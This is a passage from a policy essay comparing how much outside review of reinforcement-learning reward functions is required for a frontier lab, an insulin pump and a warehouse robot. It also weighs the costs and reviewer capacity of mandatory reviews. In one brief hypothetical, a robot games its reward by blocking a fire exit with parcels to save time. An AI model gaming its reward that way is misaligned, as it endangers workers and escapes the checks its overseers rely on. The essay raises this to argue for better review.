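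The pump's manufacturer faces the most demanding review. It would usually need permission from the FDA and an ethics board before testing the pump on patients, so outsiders would examine the pump before its learning could hurt anyone. The manufacturer would then need FDA clearance to sell it. If its change plan let the pump adjust its estimate of a patient's response to insulin by up to 20%, the manufacturer could release those adjustments without new clearance, but it would probably have to apply again if it later changed the reward to save insulin. The FDA's reviewers know a great deal about insulin, but no rule requires any of them to specialise in reward hacking.

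The robot's maker has the fewest duties. In the United States, it needs no approval before selling an industrial robot. The federal workplace safety agency has no specific standard for robots, though employers must protect their workers from recognised serious hazards. In the EU, a new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess the machine before sale if the learning system itself performs a safety function, such as deciding when to stop for a person. If a separate scanner with fixed rules stops the robot, the maker can generally do the assessment itself.

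That distinction gives the firm a good reason to choose the fixed scanner, which is probably also the safer design. But the distinction leaves out any harm that doesn't involve a safety function. For example, the robot might learn to save time by leaving parcels in front of a fire exit. The scanner would never detect a collision, and nobody outside the firm would have to review the reward.

| Stage | Frontier lab | Insulin pump | Warehouse robot |
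|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reward | No outside review | No outside review | No outside review |
| Before it learns on real people or equipment | No outside review | Usually the FDA and an ethics board | No outside review |
| Before release | Outside evaluators under the EU code | FDA | Outside body, only in the EU and only if learning performs a safety function |
| After release | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | FDA, for significant changes outside the plan | No routine outside review |

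None of the three has to consult anyone while the reward function is still being planned, which is when Holtman recommended doing it. The pump's maker comes closest to having to, because it knows the FDA will ask hard questions later and so has a reason to ask them itself first.

### Should more developers have to consult?

Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, from a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, argues that independent assessors bring a wider range of expertise and make people more willing to trust the results. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also supports outside review, noting that several companies had published no safety framework and many omitted safety evaluations from their reports. Both are defending reviews of the most advanced models. The argument about expertise also applies to smaller systems, but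 the one about trust is weaker for a product that the public has never heard of.

The industry is divided over rules that require outside reviews. Some industry groups called the external risk assessments in the third draft of the EU code "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. The Center Square, a news service, reported broad support for the Illinois bill among industry leaders. OpenAI backed the bill but a trade group opposed it, according to da Costa's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

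A $15,000 review costs 0.003% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 3% for one that earns $500,000. Requiring a review for every RL system would burden makers of simple products the most, even though many of those products could do little harm.

There may also be too few qualified reviewers. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter supported a staff of 100 for the unit that oversees AI safety, although they expected the chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies. If 10,000 smaller projects a year each needed five days of review, that would take about 230 full-time reviewers. If developers couldn't find that many, a lot of the reviews would probably become a formality.

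Reviews could also favour companies with good connections. In August 2026 the US government had shown some companies its framework for evaluating AI models but had not published it. Critics worry that this could give some labs a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Their concern is a good reason to publish the framework, but not to drop the reviews.

A more modest reform would add questions to existing reviews. The FDA, vehicle authorities and the bodies that assess machinery could ask each applicant with a learning system to explain the system's reward, list the loopholes they looked for and say what would make them stop the system. Reviewers would need some training, but this wouldn't require a new agency, and developers would have to think about the questions before applying. The reform still wouldn't cover the landlord or most makers of warehouse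 robots, because they don't submit their systems to anyone for review.
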